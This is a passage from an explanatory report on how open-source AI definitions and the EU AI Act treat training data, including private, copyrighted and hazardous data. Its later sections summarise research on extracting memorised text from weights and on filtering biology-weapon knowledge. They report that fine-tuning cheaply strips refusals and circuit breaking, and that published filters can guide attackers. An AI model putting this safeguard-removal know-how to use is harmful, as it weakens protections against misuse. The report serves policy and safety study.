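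Under the waiver, an open-weight developer need not write the technical documentation that a closed developer must have ready for the Commission, so regulators may know less about the open model. This documentation includes where the training data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and its main characteristics. The OSAID requires every developer to publish much the same information. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption by the transparency that open models offer, but concedes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or the developer's respect for copyright. The copyright policy and the public summary therefore remain compulsory.

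The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers use it to report the types of data and their approximate size in very broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must name the large public datasets they used and describe the text they scraped, the user data they collected and the synthetic data they generated. They also explain how they handled opt-outs and removed illegal content.

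For scraped text, a large company lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A small company lists the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each scraped 40,000 domains, the large company would list 4,000 and the small one 1,000. For data under commercial licences, developers need only disclose that they have such licences and which kinds of content they cover.

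The main purpose of this summary is to let people such as an author find out whether a company scraped her publisher's website, though only if the site was large enough to be listed. It would be little help to the botanist who wanted to rebuild a model, because it omits most of the domains and does not identify the archives she would have to buy. The OSAID requires a list of all public and purchasable sources. But every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish the summary, including those that never claim to be open and so have no reason to follow the OSAID.

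The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. Mahinovs's example of 100,000 chips running for a month would use ten times as many. Developers of these models have all four basic duties, however open their licence. They must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its risks. In addition, they must report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

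According to the preamble, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse these developers. Transparency may help people study a dangerous model without making it less dangerous. The preamble adds that some measures may be harder to take after an open release. A company can change a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The preamble therefore urges developers who plan an open release to notify the Commission early.

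These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that wrongly claims the open-source exemption therefore risks a fine for failing to write the required documents. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

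### The definitions side by side

The table shows the minimum that each definition requires and whether it lets the licence restrict how people use the model. Debian has no row because it withdrew its resolution before a vote. The Free Software Foundation's row combines its 2024 statement with its April 2026 list.

| Definition | Weights | Training code | Training data | Account of the data | Test results | Limits on use |
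|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Complete description and lists of sources | No | None |
| G7: Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All | No | No | None |
| G7: Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All that the developer can share | For the missing data only | No | None |
| G7: Open Weights AI | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| G7: Weights Available AI | Yes | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
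| Free Software Foundation (not final) | Yes | Yes | All, with the four freedoms | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | Yes | No | No | Data card | Yes | None |
| Model Openness Framework, Class II | Yes | Yes | No | Data card | Yes, with test code and data | None |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Yes | Yes | All, under any licence | Data card | Yes, with test code and data | None on the model or code |
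| EU AI Act, open-source exemption | Yes | No | No | Public summary | No, unless the model has systemic risk; then to regulators | Narrow safety terms |

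## Private and licensed training data

Developers can often lawfully train on data that privacy law, copyright law or contracts forbid them to publish. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and the G7's Open Source AI label both accept a description in place of such data. How much outsiders lose depends on what the description contains and on whether the developer could have managed with data it was free to share.

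### Permission to train without permission to share

Health records are the clearest case of training data that can't be published. A hospital in the EU may use its patients' records for research if it has a legal basis and takes precautions, but it can't post them on a website. Deleting the names often doesn't make the records anonymous. If a small town has one 94-year-old beekeeper, his neighbours will recognise him from his age and job. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lists the American and European privacy laws, HIPAA and the GDPR, among the reasons hospitals and banks cannot share their data. It also mentions laws that require some data to stay inside a country.

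Under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, a developer may copy a published work for analysis if it can lawfully read the work and the owner hasn't opted out in a machine-readable form. The exception doesn't let the developer republish its copies. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, notes that republishing web pages in a dataset without consent infringes copyright, and that nobody can get consent from every author on the web.

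It can also be hard to tell who has opted out. Common Crawl leaves out sites that disallow crawlers in a robots.txt file, but owners can opt out in other machine-readable ways. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a "Dutch-first" pretraining dataset, gives this as the reason for using only the permissively licensed parts of Common Crawl.

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. A court could find that training on a novel is fair use but distributing it in a dataset is not. For purchased text, the contract determines what the developer may do. It may, for example, allow training for three years but forbid sharing copies of the text.

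The same text can also be in copyright in one country and out of copyright in another. George Orwell's *1984* has been out of copyright in Ireland since 2021 but stays in copyright in the United States until the end of 2044. A developer in Ireland could publish a training dataset that includes the novel, but someone who redistributed it in the United States would probably infringe copyright. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists such differences among its reasons for its exception, along with the protections that cover much Indigenous knowledge. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Position* that unclear copyright, licences and jurisdiction make it risky for open-source developers to share data with each other.

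### A hospital's three sources

Suppose a hospital in Cork trains a model to read emergency doctors' notes and flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The training data consists of 400,000 medical articles from the web, a clinical handbook bought from a publisher, and notes on 20,000 patients. The hospital publishes the weights and code, and a hospital in Galway wants to build on its work.

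A file listing each article's web address, licence, download date and hash is sufficient disclosure for the articles. Cork would also include the script that selected them and say what the script left out, such as retracted papers. Galway could then collect nearly the same text and read any article that the model seems to misreport.

Cork could also republish the articles that have open licences. For comparison, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles in a medical dataset (54 per cent) had permissive licences. The developer fine-tuned one model on all the articles but kept it private, after finding no settled answer on whether weights trained on articles without permissive licences may have an open licence. The developer released a model fine-tuned only on the permissively licensed articles. Both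 started from an Alibaba model whose training text is not public, so this precaution covered only the fine-tuning data.

For the handbook, Cork would name the publisher, the edition and the chapters it used, and say where to order it, what it cost and what the contract allows. The OSAID requires only a listing of the data and where to get it. But if Cork didn't name the edition, Galway might buy a later one with different antibiotic doses. Even if Cork does name it, Galway depends on the publisher still selling that edition on the same terms.

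Outsiders will never see the patients' notes, so this description has to be the most detailed. It might contain:

- **Patients:** 20,000 adults who came to the emergency department between 2016 and 2024, with their numbers by age band, sex and ethnic group. There are no children, and 2 per cent of patients opted out.
- **Contents:** every field in a record, with its units and codes, and an invented example.
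- **Labels:** two doctors read each patient's notes and marked sepsis or no sepsis. They disagreed on 7 per cent, and a senior doctor decided. About 1,000 patients had sepsis.
- **Cleaning:** a program replaced names, addresses and dates. Staff checked the notes of 2,000 patients by hand and found four with a name that the program had missed.
- **Reason for withholding:** patient confidentiality, with the address of the committee that considers requests from researchers.

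With this information, Galway could collect and label its own notes in the same way, then train a new model or fine-tune Cork's. It would also know not to rely on the model for children. If Cork had written only "anonymised clinical notes from an Irish hospital", Galway could do none of this with confidence.

Galway still couldn't check Cork's labels or search Cork's notes. Suppose Cork's doctors tend to write "sepsis screen sent" when they already suspect sepsis. The model may have learned to look for that phrase instead of the symptoms. It would then do well in Cork and badly in Galway, where doctors use other words. Someone with Cork's notes could find the cause in minutes, but Galway would see only the poor results. Galway might also have too few patients to replace Cork's data. If it has notes on 2,000 people and sepsis is as common there as in Cork, it has only about 100 sepsis cases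 to train on.

### Web addresses that stop working

Cork's list of articles is useful only while the articles stay online. *Dynaword* (2025) borrows a scale with three tiers of openness for datasets: replicable (others can reproduce the dataset), open access (they can download it) and openly licensed (they can also change it and pass it on). A list of addresses can only make a dataset replicable, the lowest tier, and may fail to do even that as pages disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. Articles in a national medical archive should last longer, but blogs and local news sites may not.

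Pages also change. Galway could use the hashes in Cork's file to detect that an article is no longer the version Cork used, but not to recover the old text. Cork could reduce the problem by using articles from a permanent archive, or by leaving a copy of its dataset with a library that has the right to keep it.

Publishing the data doesn't fully solve this, because rights holders can have a dataset removed. This happened to the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, after a copyright complaint. In *Training data access*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one commenter argues that a strict data rule would burden everyone who passes on a model, since a link to someone else's copy of the data could fail at any time. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a copy of its training text may take up one or two terabytes, roughly 70 to 140 times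 as much. A rule could limit the duty to the original developer, but the data might then become unavailable if the developer shut down.

### The loophole objection

In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, argues that a model is open source only if its training data is freely available to everyone. Critics also call the exception a loophole, because developers choose their own data and, as under the G7's rule, can sign contracts that forbid publishing it.

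The OSI replies that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law prevents developers from sharing data. A participant in *Training data access* makes a similar case about copyright. Copyright exceptions already let people train on works without permission, and open-source developers would lose that benefit if they also had to provide the works.

The claim that the alternative is no open medical models is an exaggeration. Under a strict rule, Cork could still publish its model and would lose only the label. Developers can also train medical models on millions of openly licensed articles. But these articles can't replace hurried notes from an emergency department, and a strict rule would deny the label to nearly every model trained on patients' records. The OSI's reply therefore justifies withholding the notes, which Cork had no lawful way to publish. It is a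 much weaker justification for withholding the handbook, because Cork might have used an openly licensed textbook instead.

The definition could make the loophole less attractive by requiring developers to say who forbids them to share each dataset, and whether they agreed to that restriction. Developers could also train a second model on only the data they can share, and publish both models' scores. If Cork's model catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and the version trained without the handbook catches 79 per cent, the improvement hardly justifies the loss of openness. Cork could afford a second training run, and the developer of a large model could make the comparison at a smaller scale.

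### How far openly licensed text goes

The loophole matters less if developers can build good models without private or unlicensed text. In the best-known test of this, *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

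Collecting such text takes care, because the licence attached to a dataset may not cover what is in it. Several large web collections have an open licence for the collection as a whole, but the individual pages remain under their writers' copyright. People also repost copyrighted works under licences they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering" and left out several well-known sources because of it.

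They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, and compared them with models of similar size. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
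| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma matched models from 2023 and early 2024 that were trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. It did better on exam questions and programming than on everyday situations, probably because openly licensed text includes little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport. The larger problem is the limited supply of openly licensed text. Qwen3 was trained on nearly 80 times as much text as the whole filtered collection contains, and Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

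Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, made a stricter comparison by training models of the same design on nine datasets. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the model trained on Comma's data scored below those trained on the best filtered web text. The model trained on another dataset, MixtureVitae, came close to the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection. This was mostly due to its results on two of the 11 tests, MMLU and a test of common sense, where training on data written as instructions and reasoning raises scores. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 64 per cent to 59.

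*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset that combines permissively licensed text with a large amount of AI-generated text. Kandpal and colleagues rejected AI-generated text because nobody has settled whether an open licence can cover the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. MixtureVitae has the best scores of any openly shareable dataset, but it depends partly on material that a more cautious project would not accept. Nobody has shown that openly licensed text is enough to train a leading model, though it is enough for a respectable small one.

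### Recovering training text from the weights

Withholding data does not fully protect it, because models memorise some of the text they train on. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They chose half the books at random, and the rest included famous titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

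They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the test until they reached the end. The probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the probability p that it produces a 50-token passage word for word is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which means it would take at most about 1,000 attempts on average to get it word for word. To check that passages could not reach this threshold by luck, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice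 and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

The table shows how much of two novels people could extract, depending on how high a probability they require.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
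| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but nearly all of *1984* was. Cooper and colleagues also gave this model the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", then fed its own output back to it and added the chapter headings. It produced almost the entire Harry Potter novel, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 out of 1.

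A court might therefore treat a published model as a copy of some of the books, and each download as distributing that copy. US courts had not accepted this argument when Cooper and colleagues wrote. If they did, open-weight developers would be more exposed than companies that keep their weights on their own servers, and Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for that difference. Cork has a similar problem with its handbook, because its contract forbids copying and its weights may contain whole chapters.

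The patients' notes are probably harder to extract from the model than a famous novel, which is copied and quoted all over the web, but some could still be recovered. Shi and colleagues trained a model on mathematical documents, gave it the first 32 tokens of 10,000 of them, and sampled ten continuations of each. For 1.6 per cent of the documents, at least one continuation was nearly identical to the original, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on them. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, someone could recover the notes of 320 of Cork's patients. Medical notes may behave differently from mathematics, and an attacker would need to know or guess how each note begins, though notes often begin predictably with the patient's age, sex and complaint. Cork's own check suggests that about 40 patients' notes still contain a name.

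Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that limits each record's effect on the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. It gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. For a hospital that publishes weights, using differential privacy matters at least as much as keeping the notes it trained on private.

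### Access without publication

Some arrangements let outsiders do more than read a description of the data. A developer can require people to identify themselves and accept conditions before they download a dataset. MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, is available to researchers who take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. OpenSAFELY, which covers patients in England, keeps the records where they are. Researchers write their code using made-up records, and the system runs it on the real ones and releases only results that staff have checked.

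Under either arrangement, a researcher from Galway could discover that Cork's model relies on "sepsis screen sent" and tell Cork how to fix it. But someone has to approve each request and may turn down a journalist or a competitor, so gated data is not open in the free-software sense. Researchers can still learn more from it than from a description.

Cork could also publish synthetic notes, which a program generates to resemble the real ones. Galway could use them to test its code and see the format. They are less useful for finding mistakes, because a generator that smooths over rare cases may lose the errors Galway is looking for. A generator that copies the notes too closely may reveal information about real patients.

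FlexOlmo, which AI2 developed with several universities, lets organisations train a model together without exchanging data. It works in four steps:

1. A coordinator trains a model on public text and gives each organisation a copy.
2. Each organisation adds a module, called an expert, and trains only that module on its own data. The rest of the model stays fixed, so that experts trained in different places still work together.
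3. The organisation also computes a short numerical summary of its data, which the model uses to decide which text to send to which expert.
4. The coordinator joins the experts into one model, without needing anyone's data.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, Reddit posts and mathematics. The public model averaged 42.4 on 31 tests, and the combined model averaged 52.4. In a smaller experiment, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, against 51.5 for a single model trained on all the data with twice the computation. An organisation can also withdraw by removing its expert, which removes all the influence of its data. If one patient in Cork objected, the hospital would have to retrain only its own expert.

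Cork and Galway could use this method to benefit from each other's patient notes, but it might work less well for them. Each organisation in the experiment trained its expert on 50 billion tokens. If Cork has 500 tokens of notes per patient, its total is 10 million, which is 5,000 times smaller. FlexOlmo also doesn't let anyone inspect the notes, so a published model would still need the same description.

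All these arrangements require someone to decide who gets access and on what terms. The OSI and the think tank Open Future discussed this with a group of experts in Paris in October 2024. In the resulting white paper, Open Future's *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, Tarkowski (2025) calls for a shift from open data to data commons, which are shared collections with rules about their use, and for involving people beyond developers and dataset compilers. The paper's priorities include data stewards, ways for people to signal how others may use their work, and compensation.

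In Cork, a steward might be an independent trust, with patients on its board, that decides which researchers can see the notes. That would be better than leaving the decision to the hospital, which has an interest in hiding its mistakes. But under both the OSAID and the G7's labels, a hospital that let such a trust admit researchers would get the same classification as one that published a description and refused every request.

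## Hazardous training data

Privacy and copyright law protect the people who appear in a dataset or own the text in it. Hazardous data puts other people at risk, because publishing it could itself help someone cause serious harm, and the law often lets a developer publish it anyway. Developers deal with such data in four situations:

- They collect material that is illegal to hold, such as images of child sexual abuse.
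- They remove dangerous material before training, as the gardening society did with the instructions for making a banned pesticide.
- They train on dangerous material, as the society would have done if its volunteers had left the instructions in.
- They use harmful prompts and answers to teach a model to refuse, such as questions about poisoning a neighbour's dog.

The exceptions in the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and the G7's labels work well enough for patients' records and copyrighted books, but they do not fit all four of these situations.

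### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than 5.85 billion images on the public web, with a caption for each. The non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl, and LAION (2023) stresses that it does not contain the images themselves. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on the linked images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* revealed that the linked images included known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, 1,008 of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset.

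LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. Two child-protection organisations, one British and one Canadian, had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION already had hashes of the images in its own dataset, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. With more hashes from Stanford, it found and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead by then. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, commended the improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

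LAION also had to avoid revealing which links were illegal. Anyone with the old dataset can find the missing links by comparing it with the new one. But LAION removed about 65 million other links at the same time, using keywords and an automatic score for sexual content, so only about one in 29,000 of the missing links matched the hashes. People who hold old copies can therefore delete everything that is missing without learning which links were illegal. This works only if they have no other way to narrow the list down.

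The case also supports publishing data. LAION's published filters had missed these links, and Thiel could discover this because the dataset was public. If a closed developer had scraped the same pages, no outsider could have checked. But everyone who downloaded LAION-5B before the discovery had received the addresses.

A developer who trained on the original images cannot lawfully publish them. The G7's exception for data that is legally impossible to share clearly applies. The Free Software Foundation makes no exception, so the developer would have to retrain without the images before calling the model free. The OSAID accepts a description of the data, but it and the G7's glossary also require a list of public sources, with no exception for illegal material. If read literally, both texts require a list of addresses of abuse images, though nobody would seriously demand one.

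### Removing dangerous text before training

None of these definitions requires a developer to publish material removed before training, because that material is not training data. The Open Source Initiative does require the full filtering code, and its allowance for unshareable data doesn't cover that code. The G7 counts filtering code as training code, so both of its open-source labels require it. The Free Software Foundation also asks for it.

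*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of what such a filter can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the filtering. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts from published biology papers that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched about 410 million documents for 6,178 technical terms and flagged the 8.4 per cent that contained at least two of them. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the dataset. The table compares two filtered models with an unfiltered model, both before and after circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. Guessing would score about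 25 per cent on either biology test.

| Model | Biology proxy test, options shown | Biology proxy test, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list, with the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |

Filtering brought the biology scores much closer to the level of random guessing and left general ability about the same. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The most thorough version of the filter increased training computation by 0.83 per cent.

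Circuit breaking did at least as well on the test with options shown, but it was much easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to roughly the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid its protection.

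This makes the training data the preferred form for making one safety-relevant change, which is removing a body of knowledge so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore it. A late checkpoint helps little, because the unfiltered model already averaged 37.2 on the two biology tests before the last 50 billion tokens of training, compared with 39.7 at the end.

O'Brien and colleagues could do this work because others had published a large web dataset and the design of the Pythia models. One of their training runs took about 15,600 chip-hours, or about $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a university could afford to repeat it.

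EleutherAI released the filtering code and 18 models from its Deep Ignorance project, including one trained on unfiltered data, but as a precaution it withheld the documents it had filtered out. According to the unfiltered model's page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the models from the main pretraining stage have 101 checkpoints each.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract with the question. The filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

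Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

The resistance to fine-tuning is also modest in absolute terms. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. An attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since the biology papers they used came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Their results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, and better attacks may exist.

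Public claims have sometimes gone further than this evidence. The filtered model's scores rose with further training, but Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement that it had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, more carefully claims resistance to tampering but not immunity.

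O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since become more pessimistic. He worries that the paper was "too rosy" and considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. In 2025 he argued that someone who can already find a dangerous document gains little from having a model read it. He now thinks this was a mistake, because AI agents help him greatly even with work he knows how to do himself. A reader of an earlier post also warned that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and physics.

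Filtering pretraining data may still be the best protection available for open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

### Dangerous data that is legal to share

Suppose the gardening society had trained its model on the pesticide instructions, which appeared on forty web pages and in a recipe a retired chemist had written for the society. Publishing the recipe is legal in the society's country.

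The G7's exception does not cover the recipe, because sharing it is legally and technically possible. The society would have to publish it or settle for the Open Weights label, which also applies to developers who withhold everything. The exception would apply if an anti-terrorism or export law prohibited publication. The Free Software Foundation would call the model nonfree unless the society published the recipe with permission to change and share it, though the foundation might consider using the model excusable.

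Version 1.0 of the OSAID does not require the release of any training data, so the society must describe the recipe but can withhold it. The definition does not define "unshareable" data, and the Open Source Initiative's FAQ offers support both for and against counting the recipe as unshareable. The FAQ describes unshareable data as data that a developer cannot share "for explainable reasons", and danger is an explainable reason. But it also counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. It treats responsible development as a separate conversation, but says that the definition puts no barrier in the way of developers who want to practise it. A duty to publish the recipe would be such a barrier, so the more sensible reading lets the society withhold it.

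According to a reply in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, the data clause in draft 0.0.8 was "vague on purpose" so that it would survive changes in technology. The vagueness gives developers room for judgement, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same recipe.

The OSAID is stricter about the forty web pages, because the society must list their addresses. They would be hard to pick out in a list of a million pages. But if the society had trained a small model only on pages about pesticides, the list would make it easier for a poisoner to find useful information.

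The refusal examples raise a smaller problem. A question about poisoning a dog, followed by a refusal, contains no harmful information. But developers also train models on pairs of answers, and the worse answer may be a full set of instructions. The society could publish the questions and refusals and withhold the harmful answers. The G7's exception wouldn't cover those answers either.

| Situation | OSAID 1.0 | G7: Open Source AI | Free Software Foundation |
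|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal to hold, used in training | Description, and literally a list of any public addresses | Excused, with the same information instead | Not free |
| Removed before training | Filtering code and a description of the method | Filtering code | Scripts that process the data |
| Dangerous but legal to share, used in training | Description, plus addresses if public; FAQ unclear on releasing the data | Must publish | Must publish, with the four freedoms |
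| Harmful prompts and answers for teaching refusals | Description; FAQ unclear on releasing the data | Must publish | Must publish, with the four freedoms |

Under all three definitions, the easiest way for a developer to avoid publishing dangerous data is to remove it before training. This incentive is useful, though probably accidental.

### What publication adds once the weights are out

Withholding dangerous training text may seem pointless once a developer has released the weights of a model that learned from it. People can ask the model for the information, and O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undoes existing safeguards within several hundred steps. Because refusals are so easy to remove, withholding the harmless part of the refusal examples protects almost nothing, while publishing it would help a worried parent find out why the model won't discuss foxgloves.

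But the documents are more reliable than the model. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got more than half of the biology questions wrong, even though they were multiple choice. Someone could also give the documents to a much more capable model. Publishing them adds the most risk when the developer created them, like the chemist's recipe, and the least when they were already easy to find.

A filtered model's weights contain little of the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker's main difficulty is finding good text to train the model on or put in its prompt. Publishing the documents that were filtered out would supply that text. The case for withholding them is therefore stronger than for most dangerous data that the model did learn from.

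Whether to release the weights is a separate, earlier decision. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer who considers its training data too dangerous to publish should at least explain why the weights are safer to release.

### What a published filter gives away

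Suppose the society replaces its volunteers with a program that searches a million web pages for 300 chemical terms and removes 500 pages. Sixty of those pages contain instructions for making the pesticide, and most of the rest explain how to dispose of old tins safely. If the society publishes the program, other gardeners can notice that the model has lost useful safety advice, suggest a better list of terms, and look for instructions that the program missed.

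Anyone who runs the filter on the same million pages has to search only 500 of them. A better filter would save them more work, and a perfect one would pick out exactly the sixty pages with instructions.

Withholding the matches does little to prevent this if the original text is public. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents, but their full filtering run took only a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The search for terms doesn't need such chips and would cost much less. The risk was small in their case, and EleutherAI explains that it could be relatively open because the knowledge was only a proxy, a reason that would not apply to a developer filtering for real weapons instructions.

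Publication did let outsiders judge the filter. In one test, the term list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. Most developers who mention filtering give no such figures. O'Brien and colleagues say that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had not explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. More recently, the Chinese company Moonshot claimed to have filtered the data for a new Kimi model to limit its hacking ability, according to the discussion under O'Brien's 2026 post. One commenter took the model seriously but found the results on the company's private tests weak.

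The Open Source Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI* lists open filtering code among the things developers need for AI to be truly open. Disclosing this code seems right for most subjects, because filters make many mistakes and a list of ordinary technical terms tells an expert little. The case for disclosure is weaker for the few subjects where an accurate filter would save an attacker months of searching.

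### Biological sequences

Models of DNA and proteins raise the same questions. Evo 2's developers disclosed the category of data they excluded from their open-weight DNA model: viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. This disclosure let other researchers test the exclusion, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that it was not very durable.

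Withholding sequences that a model was trained on may not fully protect them either, because outsiders may be able to recover them from the model. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) studies this risk in Evo 2, and Cooper and colleagues found a similar risk with novels.

In 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that access to biological data should depend on how dangerous it is. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply to the small share that could most help a model with dangerous pathogens. The G7's exception would apply only if a government made these controls law, because under voluntary controls a developer could still legally publish the data, even though it would be just as dangerous.

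### Ways to disclose less than everything

The society could describe what it removed without publishing its filtering program. It might report that it took out 500 pages about one class of pesticide, that about 60 contained instructions, and how it estimated the number it had missed. This would reveal little and take almost no work, but readers would have to trust the figures and could not improve the filter. A description alone would also not satisfy the OSAID or the G7's definition of Open Source AI, which require the filtering code.

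Publishing the filter but not the matches satisfies both. It works best when the filtered text is private or the matches include much harmless material, as with LAION's 65 million extra links. A developer might also publish the program but keep the list of terms secret, though the OSAID seems to rule this out by requiring a full specification. Hashes that a child-protection organisation supplies in confidence raise the same problem. LAION suggests that such organisations could share their lists more widely by mixing in many irrelevant hashes. This suits exact copies of known images better than text, which people often reword.

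Researchers could also apply to see the filter and the removed material, as they can with some medical records. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used are available to people who register, and Re-LAION-5B requires users to state their affiliation and agree to conditions. Applicants could easily get past either requirement by lying. More dangerous material would need stricter checks on applicants, a secure place to work and funding for both. None of the definitions treats this kind of access as publication, so offering it doesn't help a release qualify for a label. An exception for hazardous filters could require developers to offer such access and to publish a description of the filter and its error rates.

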